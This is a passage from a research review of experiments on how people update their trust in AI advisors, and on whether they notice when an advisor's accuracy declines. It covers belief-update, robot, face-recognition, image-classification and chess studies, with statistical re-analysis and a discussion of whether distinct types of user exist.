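Although errors have a strong effect on users' ratings, the ratings often don't change at all. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-examined the data from their earlier study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Its 240 participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, they decided whether to use the AI, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and it changed by less than 5 points in another 9%.

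The original study compared people's reports with a running average that included a starting opinion, and found that people moved in the right direction but not far enough. Reports moved 0.49 points for every point the running average moved. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the reports that moved, the figure was 0.95. The low average came largely from mixing many reports that didn't change with a few that changed about as much as they should. Counting only the reports that moved favours large changes, however, so the higher figure doesn't show that people learned almost perfectly.

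Participants were more likely to change their report after a surprising result. The odds of a change were 3.8 times as high when the result completely contradicted the participant's belief as when it matched perfectly. When participants did change their report, they moved it by an average of 0.19 points for each point of surprise, much as a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.19 would. Since only about a third of reports changed, the average learning rate across all trials would be roughly 0.06.

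There was also some sign that people respond differently to errors and successes. When the surprise was equally large, they were slightly less likely to change their reports after the AI had been right than after it had been wrong. A delta rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news best described 26% of the series of ten reports, second only to no updating, which best described 36%. Li and Steyvers likewise used separate learning rates for trials on which the AI was right or wrong. But ten reports are too few to identify a person's rule reliably. When Biswas and colleagues simulated people who followed the rule with separate rates, they identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

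Participants may repeat a report even though their belief has changed, because the change was small (from 80% to 82%, say), because they round to the nearest ten, or because they are tired of answering the same question. Still, those who never changed a report in all 30 trials seem to have missed something worth learning. Their results were just as surprising as everyone else's, but their reports were off by about 30 points at both the beginning and the end, while the other participants' error fell from 31 points to 21.

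Maier, Menold and McComb (2022), in *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, found a similar pattern in how people invested. In their simulation, 45 participants divided their funds between four stocks and an AI that invested in the same stocks. After each of 30 turns, they saw how well they and the AI had done. The paper treats the share given to the AI as trust, though strictly it measures reliance. Participants changed this share only about once every three turns, and the proportion who changed it fell by an average of 0.58 percentage points per turn, or about 17 points over the simulation.

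As with the belief reports, excluding turns without a change made the response to performance much clearer. The difference between the AI's returns and the participant's own explained 14% of the variation in the remaining changes, compared with 4% across all turns. However, participants could leave an allocation unchanged without having failed to learn. The more money the AI received, the more likely it was to do worse than the participant, so it had no fixed quality to discover. A participant who settled on an even split had no obvious reason to keep adjusting it.

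Average trust can also stay flat when accuracy changes. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found no significant difference in trust between the blocks of an experiment in which automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust depended on the automation's initial reliability but did not follow later changes, even though participants received immediate feedback on their performance.

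### How both findings can be true

Users can react strongly to errors and still rarely change their ratings, partly because a good advisor's successes are unsurprising. Suppose a user has an estimate of 90% and a learning rate of 0.1, and changes their rating only when it differs from their estimate by at least 5 points. An error lowers the estimate by 9 points, so the user lowers the rating at once. Each correct answer after that raises the estimate by about 2 points, so the user waits until the third one before raising the rating. The estimate changes after every answer, but most of the ratings are the same as the one before, and the changes that stand out are the drops after errors.

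Ratings can also settle because each answer matters less as the record grows. If a user keeps a running average, an error lowers an estimate of 90% by 8 points after ten answers but by less than 1 point after 100. A correct answer raises it by 0.9 points after ten answers and by 0.1 points after 100. An error has nine times the effect of a correct answer in both cases, but after 100 answers both effects are too small for most people to report.

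When the advisor's accuracy later declines, the user with the constant learning rate still responds to each error as strongly as before, and because there are now three times as many errors, the rating soon falls. If the user with the running average also ignores changes of less than 5 points, they respond more slowly the longer the advisor had been good. After ten answers at 90%, it takes only three or four answers at 70% to lower the rating. After 100 answers at 90%, it takes about 33, and after 1,000 it takes about 330.

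The experiments are too short to show which of these patterns develops over months of use. Participants gave ten reports per task in Biswas and colleagues' data, and at most 160 in the ship experiments. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may become so confident in their estimate that they stop updating it unless something notable happens. They might then reconsider after a few conspicuous errors close together, but not after the same number spread over several weeks.

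## Experiments in which the advisor's accuracy changed

In most of the experiments described so far, the system's accuracy stayed the same and participants only had to learn what it was. When it changed, as in the experiments with ships and coloured dots, participants usually learned the correct answer after every trial, which few real users do. Other researchers have changed a system's accuracy with and without this feedback and looked for signs that people noticed. Some conclude that people notice a decline, and others that they do little better than guess.

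### Judging whether a system has changed

People should be most likely to notice a change when they are watching for it and can see every outcome. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, created these conditions in virtual reality. Twenty students watched a simulated robot arm sort objects into two coloured bins, one object every four seconds. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was, and from that moment its reliability either stayed the same or changed. They pressed again when they noticed a change, pressed a third time when they felt confident about the new level, and then said whether the robot had become better or worse. At each step they could report no change instead.

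The robot was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time before the first button press, and its accuracy afterwards was also one of these levels. Each participant saw all nine combinations three times, mixed with ten trials at random levels to keep them from learning the three values. The table shows how often participants gave the correct verdict (better, worse or unchanged).

| Reliability before | 25% afterwards | 50% afterwards | 75% afterwards |
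|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 41% | 63% |
| 50% | 47% | 23% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 54% | 40% |

On average, participants were right in 67% of trials with a 50-point change, 48% of trials with a 25-point change and 36% of trials with no change. Random guessing among the three verdicts would have been right 33% of the time. When the robot's accuracy had not changed, participants reported a change 64% of the time. They had some reason to expect changes, since two thirds of the main trials contained one, but they also decided quickly. The median participant felt confident about the new level after five to seven objects, depending on the condition.

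That is little evidence, as the method in the second section shows. If reliability falls from 75% to 50%, each object provides an average of 0.144 nats, almost as much as a graded answer from an advisor that has fallen from 90% to 70%. Seven objects therefore give odds of less than 3 to 1 that the robot has become worse, even for an observer who knows both levels. A fall from 75% to 25% gives odds of about 16 to 1 after five objects. Participants who watched longer were right more often, and watching time explained about 44% of the differences in correctness between people.

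Furuya and colleagues argue that participants did worse than someone who only counted successes. After its accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, the robot would sort at least four of six objects correctly 83% of the time, but participants recognised the rise in only 50% of trials. However, a robot that stayed at 50% would also get at least four right 34% of the time. Someone who took four successes as proof of a rise would therefore catch most real rises but also report many that hadn't happened.

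False alarms were just as common in an experiment where participants judged the results themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people online to look for other photographs of the person in a portrait from the American Civil War. Each participant did eight searches. For each one, the software used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, without telling the participant which. Participants decided which of the ranked results showed the same person, rated the model's accuracy, and then judged how similar the model was to the one in the previous search. The paper describes no feedback on whether their matches were right.

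The two models behaved very differently. In a small benchmark, the older one returned about 378 results per search on average and the newer one about 20, which included a higher share of the correct matches. Yet when participants judged whether the model had changed, only 49% of their 1,764 judgments were correct. They recognised 57% of the real changes but only 38% of the cases in which the model had stayed the same.

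In Mohanty and colleagues' study, participants said the model was different 57% of the time when it had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. The paper describes them as better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but a tendency to answer "different" would produce the same pattern. Treating the two figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of −0.12, which means that participants could not tell the two situations apart. The 57% is therefore not evidence that most people notice a change of model.

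Nearly every search used a new portrait, so poor results could come from a weaker model or a harder photograph. Users of an advisor face the same difficulty whenever their cases vary. Some participants explained the differences in other ways. One thought the model was taking ethnic features into account. Mohanty and colleagues interpret this as a belief that a single model was adapting to the photograph.

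Participants' accuracy ratings were more informative than their judgments about whether the model had changed. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the newer model an average of 34 and the older one 18, although they didn't know which they were using. They also scrolled through about 12 fewer results with the newer model and found 63% of the correct matches, compared with 56% with the older one. None of this required them to notice a switch, because a shorter list gives people less to scroll through. Participants' behaviour stayed almost the same when they believed the model had changed.

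In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available and let them switch between the old and new ones for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Their explanations often contradicted each other, and some users thought the old model was slower, although both took equally long. Users who are told that a model has changed may still disagree about what changed and whether it helped.

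### A phase of worse advice

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a single unannounced period of worse advice, whereas the robot and the face-recognition software changed repeatedly and researchers asked participants about each change. Their 131 participants each took part in one of four versions of the experiment, in a laboratory or online. Some sorted coloured shapes into two types according to a rule they had to work out, while others judged whether pictures of faces, objects, animals or landscapes were real or AI-generated. All participants judged 216 pictures alone, then another 216 in a second session with advice from a supposed AI.

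The advice came in nine blocks of 24 pictures. It had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, 75%, 60% and then 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. The paper describes feedback during practice with the shapes but none during the advised trials, so participants had to judge the advice from their own knowledge. They rated their trust and distrust from 1 to 7 at five points in the session.

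Peters and Scharlau use d′ to measure how well participants told the two kinds of picture apart, not how well they told good advice from bad. It averaged 0.95 without advice. With advice, it was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. The drop doesn't show that participants failed to notice the decline, because even careful users do worse when the advice gets worse. The recovery is more informative. Peters and Scharlau had expected that seeing so many errors would make participants better at rejecting wrong advice later, but they performed no better in the last phase than in the first. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every trial, but they still gave the advice less weight after its accuracy had recovered.

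Participants did resist some errors. When the advice contradicted the answer they had given in the first session, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. But these figures cover the whole session, so they can't show whether participants became more cautious during the decline.

It is unclear whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell, but according to the results section, discussion and conclusion, the opposite happened. The printed statistics fit the abstract. They compare the third rating, which participants gave just after the 45% block, with the first two. Given the printed weights, a positive coefficient means that the third rating was higher, and the coefficient is +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust.

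The main text could still be right if the analysis reversed the rating scale, but in a separate analysis in the paper, higher trust scores went with accepting more advice, as one would expect with an ordinary scale. A labelling mistake is also possible, since another table in the paper swaps the columns for participants who switched to the advice and those who did not. A fall in trust is more plausible, and Peters and Scharlau base their discussion on it, but the published results don't establish it. They show only that trust and distrust changed in opposite directions, and by well under one point on the seven-point scale. The study also had no comparison group whose advice stayed 90% accurate, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the change.

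The timing of the change is clearer than its direction. The second rating, which came after the block at 75% accuracy, did not differ clearly from the first. Participants had little chance of noticing this first drop in accuracy. Without advice they were right about two thirds of the time, so if their errors were independent of the advisor's, they would have agreed with it on 63% of pictures when it was 90% accurate and on 58% when it was 75% accurate. The difference is about one picture in a block of 24. At 45% accuracy, agreement would have fallen to 48%, or three to four more disagreements per block than at 90%.

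After the advice recovered, the trust and distrust ratings showed no clear further change, but participants reported using the advice as much as they had originally. If trust did fall, participants went back to using an advisor they still trusted less than before.

The experiment also tested a warning. Before the advised session, Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI was good but made some errors. They also told a randomly chosen group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The abstract says that this instruction worsened performance, but the evidence is weak. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the other, with widely overlapping uncertainty intervals. Only one of the four versions of the experiment favoured the warning.

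The clearest difference was that the cautious group gained less from correct advice than the other group, while losing about as much from wrong advice. A general warning may therefore make people slightly more reluctant to accept any advice, without helping them spot the errors. Participants received the warning only once, before 216 pictures, and many may have stopped thinking about it by the time the advice got worse.

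### Getting worse and getting better

O'Brien and Klein found in *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017) that people generally need less evidence to conclude that something has become worse than that it has become better. If this applied to AI systems, users should notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% sooner than a rise from 70% to 90%.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) compared these two changes. The researchers showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes to mark human faces. The system's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and then 70% for one group, rose from 70% to 80% and then 90% for a second, and stayed at 80% for a third. Participants said whether the system was right about each image, which was easy because they could see whether a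 box contained a face. The researchers excluded the few participants who often got this wrong.

At the end, participants rated on a five-point scale how much the system had changed. Compared with the group that saw constant accuracy, those who saw the system improve gave ratings 1.37 standard deviations more positive, while those who saw it decline gave ratings only 0.50 standard deviations more negative. Improvement shifted ratings almost three times as much as decline did, the opposite of what O'Brien and Klein's finding would predict. With about 50 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

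The evidence was equally strong in both directions, because the declining group saw 3, 6 and 9 errors in the three rounds and the improving group saw 9, 6 and 3. It was also modest, since for an observer who did not know the starting accuracy, these counts would favour a change over constant accuracy by odds of at most 7 to 1. The weak response to the decline was therefore reasonable, and the strong response to the improvement needs explaining.

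Participants may have expected the system to learn, but this probably explains little of the asymmetry. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about half of them to correct the system's errors and told them that it would use the corrections in the next round. These participants did not differ significantly from the others in how much change they perceived.

The robot study's results leaned toward O'Brien and Klein's finding. Participants recognised 70% of the large declines and 63% of the large improvements, did slightly better on small declines than on small improvements, and noticed declines about a second sooner. But Furuya and colleagues found that direction did not significantly affect how quickly participants noticed a change, and the model that best explained whether their verdicts were correct did not include direction. The two experiments give no good reason to assume that AI users are especially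 alert to decline.

In both experiments, users could see the advisor's errors. Being quick to suspect a decline helps much less when errors are hidden, because each case gives the user little evidence. In the third section's example, a user who is right 75% of the time unaided and judges the advisor only by agreement needs about 306 cases to detect the fall from 90% to 70%. A user who demanded half as much evidence would still need about 153, more than three times the 45 needed with graded answers. The lower threshold would also cut the guaranteed average interval between false alarms from 1,000 cases to 32.

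The experiments with less visible errors don't show whether the asymmetry exists under those conditions. Mohanty and colleagues do not report upgrades and downgrades separately. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, ratings changed during the decline but not clearly during the recovery. If trust fell during the decline, this could reflect greater sensitivity to bad news, but it could also reflect the slow recovery of trust that other researchers have found.

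### The order of errors and the order of tasks

A user's trust can change with the timing of an advisor's errors, even when its accuracy stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. They imagined they were looking for military threats or for content harmful to children. After each image, they said whether they agreed with the AI and then saw the correct classification. The AI raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no errors. In a preliminary study, other people had judged which false alarms were severe.

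| Severity of the error | Error first | Error last | Error at a random point | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Low | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5. A severe error lowered trust most when it came last, while the timing of a minor error made almost no difference. The 0.26-point difference between early and late severe errors calls for some caution, because the two groups that saw no errors also differed by 0.14 points, presumably by chance. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups without errors, the timing of the error still mattered, but the evidence that it mattered more for severe errors was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Individual conditions differed significantly from each other only in the military scenario.

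Under the running average described in the previous section, 13 correct answers and one error lead to the same estimate in any order. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an error in the last of 14 answers lowers the final estimate by 10 percentage points, while an error in the first lowers it by 2.5. The ratings after severe errors look more like the delta rule, and those after minor errors look more like the running average. A rule based only on whether each answer was right can't produce both patterns.

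This experiment tests how people react to a single error, not whether they notice a lasting decline in accuracy. But it shows how a researcher could mistake one for the other. If participants rate an advisor after a fixed number of cases, the last case will be an error 10% of the time when the advisor is 90% accurate and 30% of the time when it is 70% accurate. The average rating would therefore fall after a decline even if each participant was reacting only to the latest answer. To rule this out, a researcher needs to check whether ratings are also lower after correct answers.

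An advisor's accuracy can also change when users give it a new kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants did three kinds of task, one after another. The AI's answers were scripted, and its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Each additional 10 points in participants' final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was associated with an additional 3 to 4 points in their first estimate on the next.

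Suppose two users finish a grammar task, one believing that the advisor is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. When they then start planning a trip, their estimates of its accuracy would be 9 to 12 points apart, although it will be equally accurate for both. By the experiment's standard, a rational user starts afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that handles one task well may be more likely to handle another well, so some carry-over is reasonable until the user has evidence about the new task. Carry-over becomes a problem when a user moves from a task on which the advisor is 90% accurate to one on which it is 70% accurate. The advisor has not changed, so there is no update to announce, but the user starts with too high an estimate and has to correct it from experience.

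The carry-over can extend to other systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites research by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A person just let down by one advisor may therefore suspect a decline in another whose accuracy hasn't changed.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments that changed a system's accuracy or replaced its model seem to disagree about whether people notice.

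| Experiment | Change | Visibility of errors | Sign of noticing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furuya and colleagues | 25 or 50 points, sudden, up or down | Every error visible | Verdict on each trial | 48% right for small changes, 67% for large ones; 64% false alarms |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Random switches between two models | Depended on participants' own judgment | Comparison with the previous search | 57% of changes noticed; 62% false alarms |
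| Peters and Scharlau | From 90% to 45% in three steps, then back to 90% | Depended on participants' own judgment | Trust and distrust ratings | Change only after accuracy fell below 75%; direction unclear |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | 20 points in two steps, up or down | Every error visible | Rating of change at the end | Improvement registered strongly, decline weakly |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing individuals with averages. In the face-detection experiment, the declining group gave significantly lower ratings of change than the group with constant accuracy, by 0.50 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the declining group would give a lower rating than one from the constant group only about 64% of the time. For improvement, the corresponding figure is 83%. Many individuals could therefore have missed the decline despite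 the clear difference between groups, which makes the result closer to the poor verdicts in the robot study than it first appears.

The size of the change also matters. Participants in the robot study recognised large changes more often than small ones. In the ship experiments by Strickland and colleagues, the signs of learning in participants' ratings were weakest when accuracy fell only from 90% to 70%. The steps in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau fit this pattern, but participants had also seen more errors by the time accuracy reached 45%, so the effects of size and duration can't be separated. A fall of 20 percentage points is near the lower end of the changes in all these studies, so a typical user is likely to respond weakly to it even when every error is visible.

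Outcome feedback shows users errors they couldn't recognise on their own, but it can't make up for seeing too few cases. In the robot study, participants could see every outcome but stopped watching after a handful. Participants in the face-detection experiment had to look at all 90 images, which probably helped them.

Different measures in the same experiment can lead to different conclusions. Honeycutt and colleagues found that the change in accuracy affected how much change people perceived but had no significant effect on their trust. Participants rated their trust only at the end, using statements such as "The system performs reliably." By then, every group had seen 18 errors in 90 images, so someone who rated the whole session would have had no reason to trust a declining system less than an improving one. In the face-recognition experiment, ratings differed between the two models,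 but direct judgments of change did not.

Having to correct errors can also lower users' ratings of an advisor. In the face-detection experiment, participants who corrected the system's boxes thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked its output right or wrong, whether its accuracy improved or declined. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra work made errors more memorable. When users often correct an advisor, their low ratings may therefore reflect the effort of correction as much as any decline in accuracy.

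The systems in these experiments were also much simpler than present-day assistants. The face-recognition models date from 2017 and 2021, and the other experiments used simulated or scripted systems. Errors are obvious when a robot puts an object in the wrong bin or a system draws a box around a tree, but a language model's errors can be much harder to recognise. In the conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback relied on an assistant that had always been wrong about as much as on one that had always been right. Those experiments did not test a decline, but on such difficult questions, people who don't notice that an assistant is always wrong are unlikely to notice a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%.

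## Users who detect a decline and users who do not

The average response to a decline can hide very different individual responses. Suppose users side with an advisor in an average of 60% of disagreements while it is 90% accurate, and in 40% after its accuracy falls to 70%. Every user could have become somewhat more cautious, or a third could have stopped following the advisor altogether while the other two thirds carried on as before.

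To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of each person's decisions before and after the change. They have published such records for only a few experiments, including one on chess.

### A chess advisor that got worse

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles online with an AI's help. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was advantageous, and rated on five-point scales how good they and the AI were at choosing moves. Participants gained five points for each good move and lost five for each bad one, and those with a high total won a cash prize.

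For 50 randomly chosen participants, the AI made good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other 50 got mostly bad advice first and mostly good advice last. A good suggestion was the best move available according to a chess engine, and a bad one was the seventh best, which was always disadvantageous.

This decline was three times as large as a fall from 90% to 70% and much easier to detect. By the method in the second section, each graded suggestion provides an average of 0.83 nats of evidence, more than five times as much as in the running example, so a perfect observer would need only about eight suggestions to detect the decline. However, participants received feedback only on their final move. People who rejected a suggestion never found out whether it had been good, so those who followed the AI most often saw its decline most clearly.

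Liu re-analysed the data to test how well people keep performing when advice becomes unreliable. In the group whose advice got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20, 20.8% in puzzles 21 to 25, and 32.8% in puzzles 26 to 30. The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop relative to the other group, so harder puzzles or tiredness can't explain the drop in good final moves. Forty-eight of the 50 participants had done well enough before the change for Liu to compare them with their own baseline. Only four of them (8.3%) regained at least 90% of that baseline in the last five puzzles.

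### Why 8.3% is not a detection rate

Liu measured how well people played, and someone who noticed the decline at once could still have played badly, so the results do not show that four people noticed it and 44 did not. Suppose participants followed 81% of suggestions throughout, good or bad, and otherwise played moves that were good 24% of the time. Their moves would have been good 69.6% of the time before the change and 20.8% after it, exactly as Liu found. The initial collapse is therefore what one would see if nobody had reacted. On the same assumptions, a participant who recognised the decline immediately and ignored the AI from then on would have made good moves only 24% of the time, far below 90% of the earlier rate.

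Luck could also have produced the four recoveries. Suppose all 48 participants had the same 33% chance of a good move in each of the last five puzzles. Someone with a baseline of 70% would need four good moves out of five to count as recovered, which would happen 4% of the time. Someone with a baseline of 60% would need three, which would happen 20% of the time. Four recoveries among 48 people is about the number expected from these odds, so it is not evidence of a special group.

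The partial recovery to 33% is better evidence that some people adjusted. If participants' own moves were good only 24% of the time and the suggestions 20% of the time, following the AI less could not alone have raised the average that much. Some participants may have become better at spotting which suggestions to reject, or thought harder about their own moves. The last five puzzles may also have been easier than the five before. Each participant could expect only one good suggestion in five puzzles, so an uneven spread of good suggestions would have affected the result too.

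Neither Chong and colleagues' description of the data nor Liu's re-analysis reports how often participants accepted the AI's suggestions or separates those who detected the decline from those who did not. Researchers could do both using the published files, which contain every first move, suggestion, final move and rating. For example, they could say that participants detected the decline if they lowered their rating of the AI by at least two steps after puzzle 20. The experiment had no group for whom the AI's accuracy stayed constant, but applying the same criterion to puzzles 11 to 20, when accuracy was still 80%, would give a rough false-alarm rate.

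### How many users would miss a decline by chance

Sorting people in this way creates two groups even if everyone is the same. Suppose all users of an advisor learn every outcome and conclude that the advisor has declined if it makes five or more errors in 20 answers. If its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, it will make six errors on average, but under the binomial distribution 24% of users will see fewer than five and miss the decline. If the advisor is still 90% accurate, 4% will see at least five errors and raise a false alarm. The table compares this rule with some others.

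| Rule for concluding that the advisor has declined | Misses when accuracy is 70% | False alarms when accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in 10 answers | 38% | 7% |
| 4 or more errors in 20 answers | 11% | 13% |
| 5 or more errors in 20 answers | 24% | 4% |
| 6 or more errors in 20 answers | 42% | 1% |
| 8 or more errors in 40 answers | 6% | 4% |

If all participants followed the five-error rule, chance alone would determine who missed the decline. An experimenter who found that 24% had missed it after 20 answers might still look for another explanation, such as low interest or excessive trust.

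A higher share of misses would leave something to explain. Suppose 45% of participants missed the decline. If some people never detect a decline and everyone else follows the five-error rule, the share who never do so, x, satisfies

x + 0.24 × (1 − x) = 0.45

which gives x = 28%. More than a third of the apparent non-detectors would then be ordinary users who had been unlucky. The estimate also depends on the rule. If the other participants waited for six errors, chance alone would produce 42% misses, and only about 5% of participants would be true non-detectors.

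Researchers can remove this kind of luck by showing everyone the same errors in the same order. If some participants then detect the decline and others miss it, they must have differed in how they attended to, remembered or judged the errors, although one person may also judge the same sequence differently on different days.

### What would show two kinds of user

The most obvious sign of two groups is a split in users' estimates after a decline. If some users put the advisor's accuracy near 90%, others near 70%, and few in between, almost nobody's estimate is close to the average of 80%. Identical users can also produce this pattern. If everyone keeps their estimate at 90% until the fifth error and then lowers it to 70%, after 20 answers 24% of users will still be at 90% and 76% will be at 70%.

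Showing users more answers should separate those who miss the decline by bad luck from those who are persistently unable to notice it. With twice as many answers and a rule that gives about the same false-alarm rate, chance misses drop from 24% to 6%. If 28% of users still believe the advisor is 90% accurate after 40 answers, and the same share do after 100, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Some of these users may just be slow to notice, however, because a user who keeps a running average will take hundreds of answers to lower their estimate.

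Repeating the decline is a more direct test. Among 100 identical users, about 24 would miss the first decline, and only about six of those 24 would miss the second. If there were two fixed kinds of users, most of those who missed the first would also miss the second. But the first decline changes how people approach the second, because anyone who has caught an advisor getting worse will probably be more watchful. The ship-classification experiments could provide a first test, since the advisor's accuracy changed several times for some participants, and Strickland and colleagues found that people differed widely in which learning rule described them best.

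A third test compares statistical models of the whole group. A mixture model assumes that people belong to a few distinct classes, each with its own way of responding, and estimates the size of each class. The alternative model places everyone on a single continuous range from slow to fast learners, with most people in between. The comparison is fair only if the continuous model allows a lopsided distribution. If most people respond slightly and a few respond strongly, two classes will fit better than one symmetrical bell curve, even though no gap separates the groups.

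### Evidence that people differ consistently

The belief reports analysed by Biswas and colleagues come closest to a test of consistency. The researchers identified the model that best described each of the 240 participants' reports on each of three tasks, and "no updating" fit best in about 32% of cases. The table shows how many people "no updating" described best on none, one, two or all three tasks. The third column gives the numbers expected if everyone had the same 32% chance on every task. The last column gives the numbers expected if this chance varies smoothly from person to person, with many people close to 0% and a smaller number close to 100%.

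| Tasks best described by "no updating" | People observed | Expected if everyone is alike | Expected with a smooth range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 77 | 126 |
| One | 45 | 106 | 41 |
| Two | 28 | 49 | 32 |
| All three | 42 | 8 | 41 |

More than five times as many people fell into the "no updating" category on all three tasks as would be expected if everyone were alike. Biswas and colleagues report that participants who fell into this category on two tasks had an 82% chance of falling into it on the third, compared with 11% for those who had not fallen into it on either of the other two.

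People's tendency to leave their reports unchanged is therefore fairly stable, at least within one session. This doesn't establish that there are two kinds of user, because a continuous range of this tendency reproduces the counts almost perfectly. Three tasks per person are too few to distinguish two separate classes from a continuous range with many people near its ends. Of the 240 participants, 73 also switched category between tasks, falling in the unchanged-report category for one or two of the three.

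It is also uncertain what these people have in common. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task, so none of them missed a decline. Some may have changed their beliefs without moving the slider, and a habit of leaving it alone would carry over from task to task. Biswas and colleagues warn against treating the categories as diagnoses. In their simulations, the fitting procedure correctly identified only 60% of the series that the "no updating" model had generated.

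### Sorting users by how their trust develops

Other researchers have grouped people by how their trust ratings changed over time. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) summarises several of these studies. Guo and Yang found three types among people working with automation that was 70% to 90% reliable: Bayesian decision-makers; oscillators, whose trust fluctuated dramatically; and disbelievers, whose trust was very low. Another study divided users of a recommendation robot that was 70% reliable into "followers" and "preservers" according to their behaviour.

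These types describe how people react to ordinary errors, so a researcher would still have to expose each type to a decline to find out who detects it. A disbeliever, who never trusted the advisor, has little trust to lose when it gets worse, and their low rating may come closer to its new accuracy by accident. An oscillator will lower their rating soon after a decline, but will also have done so many times before it. The same drop in rating would look like a false alarm when the advisor is 90% accurate and like a successful detection when it is 70% accurate.

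A clustering algorithm also divides people into groups even when they vary along a continuous range and don't fall into distinct types. It chooses the number of groups that best satisfies some criterion of similarity. Several studies found the same three types, which is some reassurance, but dividing any continuous range of trust histories into high, low and unstable would produce similar groups.

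*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports a driving study in which participants rated their trust in the automation at every intersection. On average, trust rose gradually while the automation performed well, dropped sharply after it performed badly and then recovered. Individual ratings varied widely around this pattern from the first rating on, and the paper concludes that a general model may not capture these differences. The average could easily include people whose trust barely changed.

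There is better evidence that people fall into distinct classes in how they make decisions with AI. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, *Mix and Match*, which found that a combination of distinct strategies described people's behaviour better than a single average process did. That result concerns the use of advice in general. A person's strategy for using advice may affect whether they notice a decline, but noticing has to be measured separately.

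### What predicts who notices

Skill at the task should help most when users don't learn the outcomes, because an expert can detect a decline much sooner than a less accurate user by comparing the advice with their own answers. With feedback on every answer, even a beginner can count errors, so skill should matter less. The results of Biswas and colleagues fit this expectation. Participants who did better on a task were no more or less likely to fall into the "no updating" category, although on individual trials people were more likely to change their report if their own answer had been right.

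In the same data, neither participants' opening belief about the AI nor their general tendency to trust automation predicted who would leave their reports unchanged. Neither did their self-confidence, knowledge of AI or enjoyment of effortful thinking. These results don't rule out moderate effects. For knowledge of AI, the data are consistent with anything from 14% lower to about 40% higher odds of leaving reports unchanged for each standard deviation increase in knowledge.

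Current trust may matter more than initial trust. On individual trials, participants with a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy were less likely to change it, even when the result was equally surprising. If this also holds when an advisor declines, the users who trust it most at that point will be the slowest to revise their estimates. However, the pattern could also arise because someone whose rating is already close to 100 has little room to raise it after another correct answer.

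The timing of evidence also appears to matter. Participants changed their reports on about 37% of the first three trials of a task, but on 29% to 33% of later ones. An advisor's accuracy usually declines after people have used it for some time, when they revise their opinion less often. Biswas and colleagues don't treat the drop as proof that time itself made people less responsive, because beliefs and experience also changed over the trials.

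Users with different types of trust have shown some personality differences, but these are hard to interpret. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) compared the three types among 45 people. Disbelievers expected less of automation than the others did. The types also differed in extraversion and agreeableness, though the difference in agreeableness was barely significant (p = 0.048). With so few people and several traits tested, at least one difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The difference in expectations is the most plausible of the three, but low expectations may explain why disbelievers gave low ratings without making them better at noticing a change.

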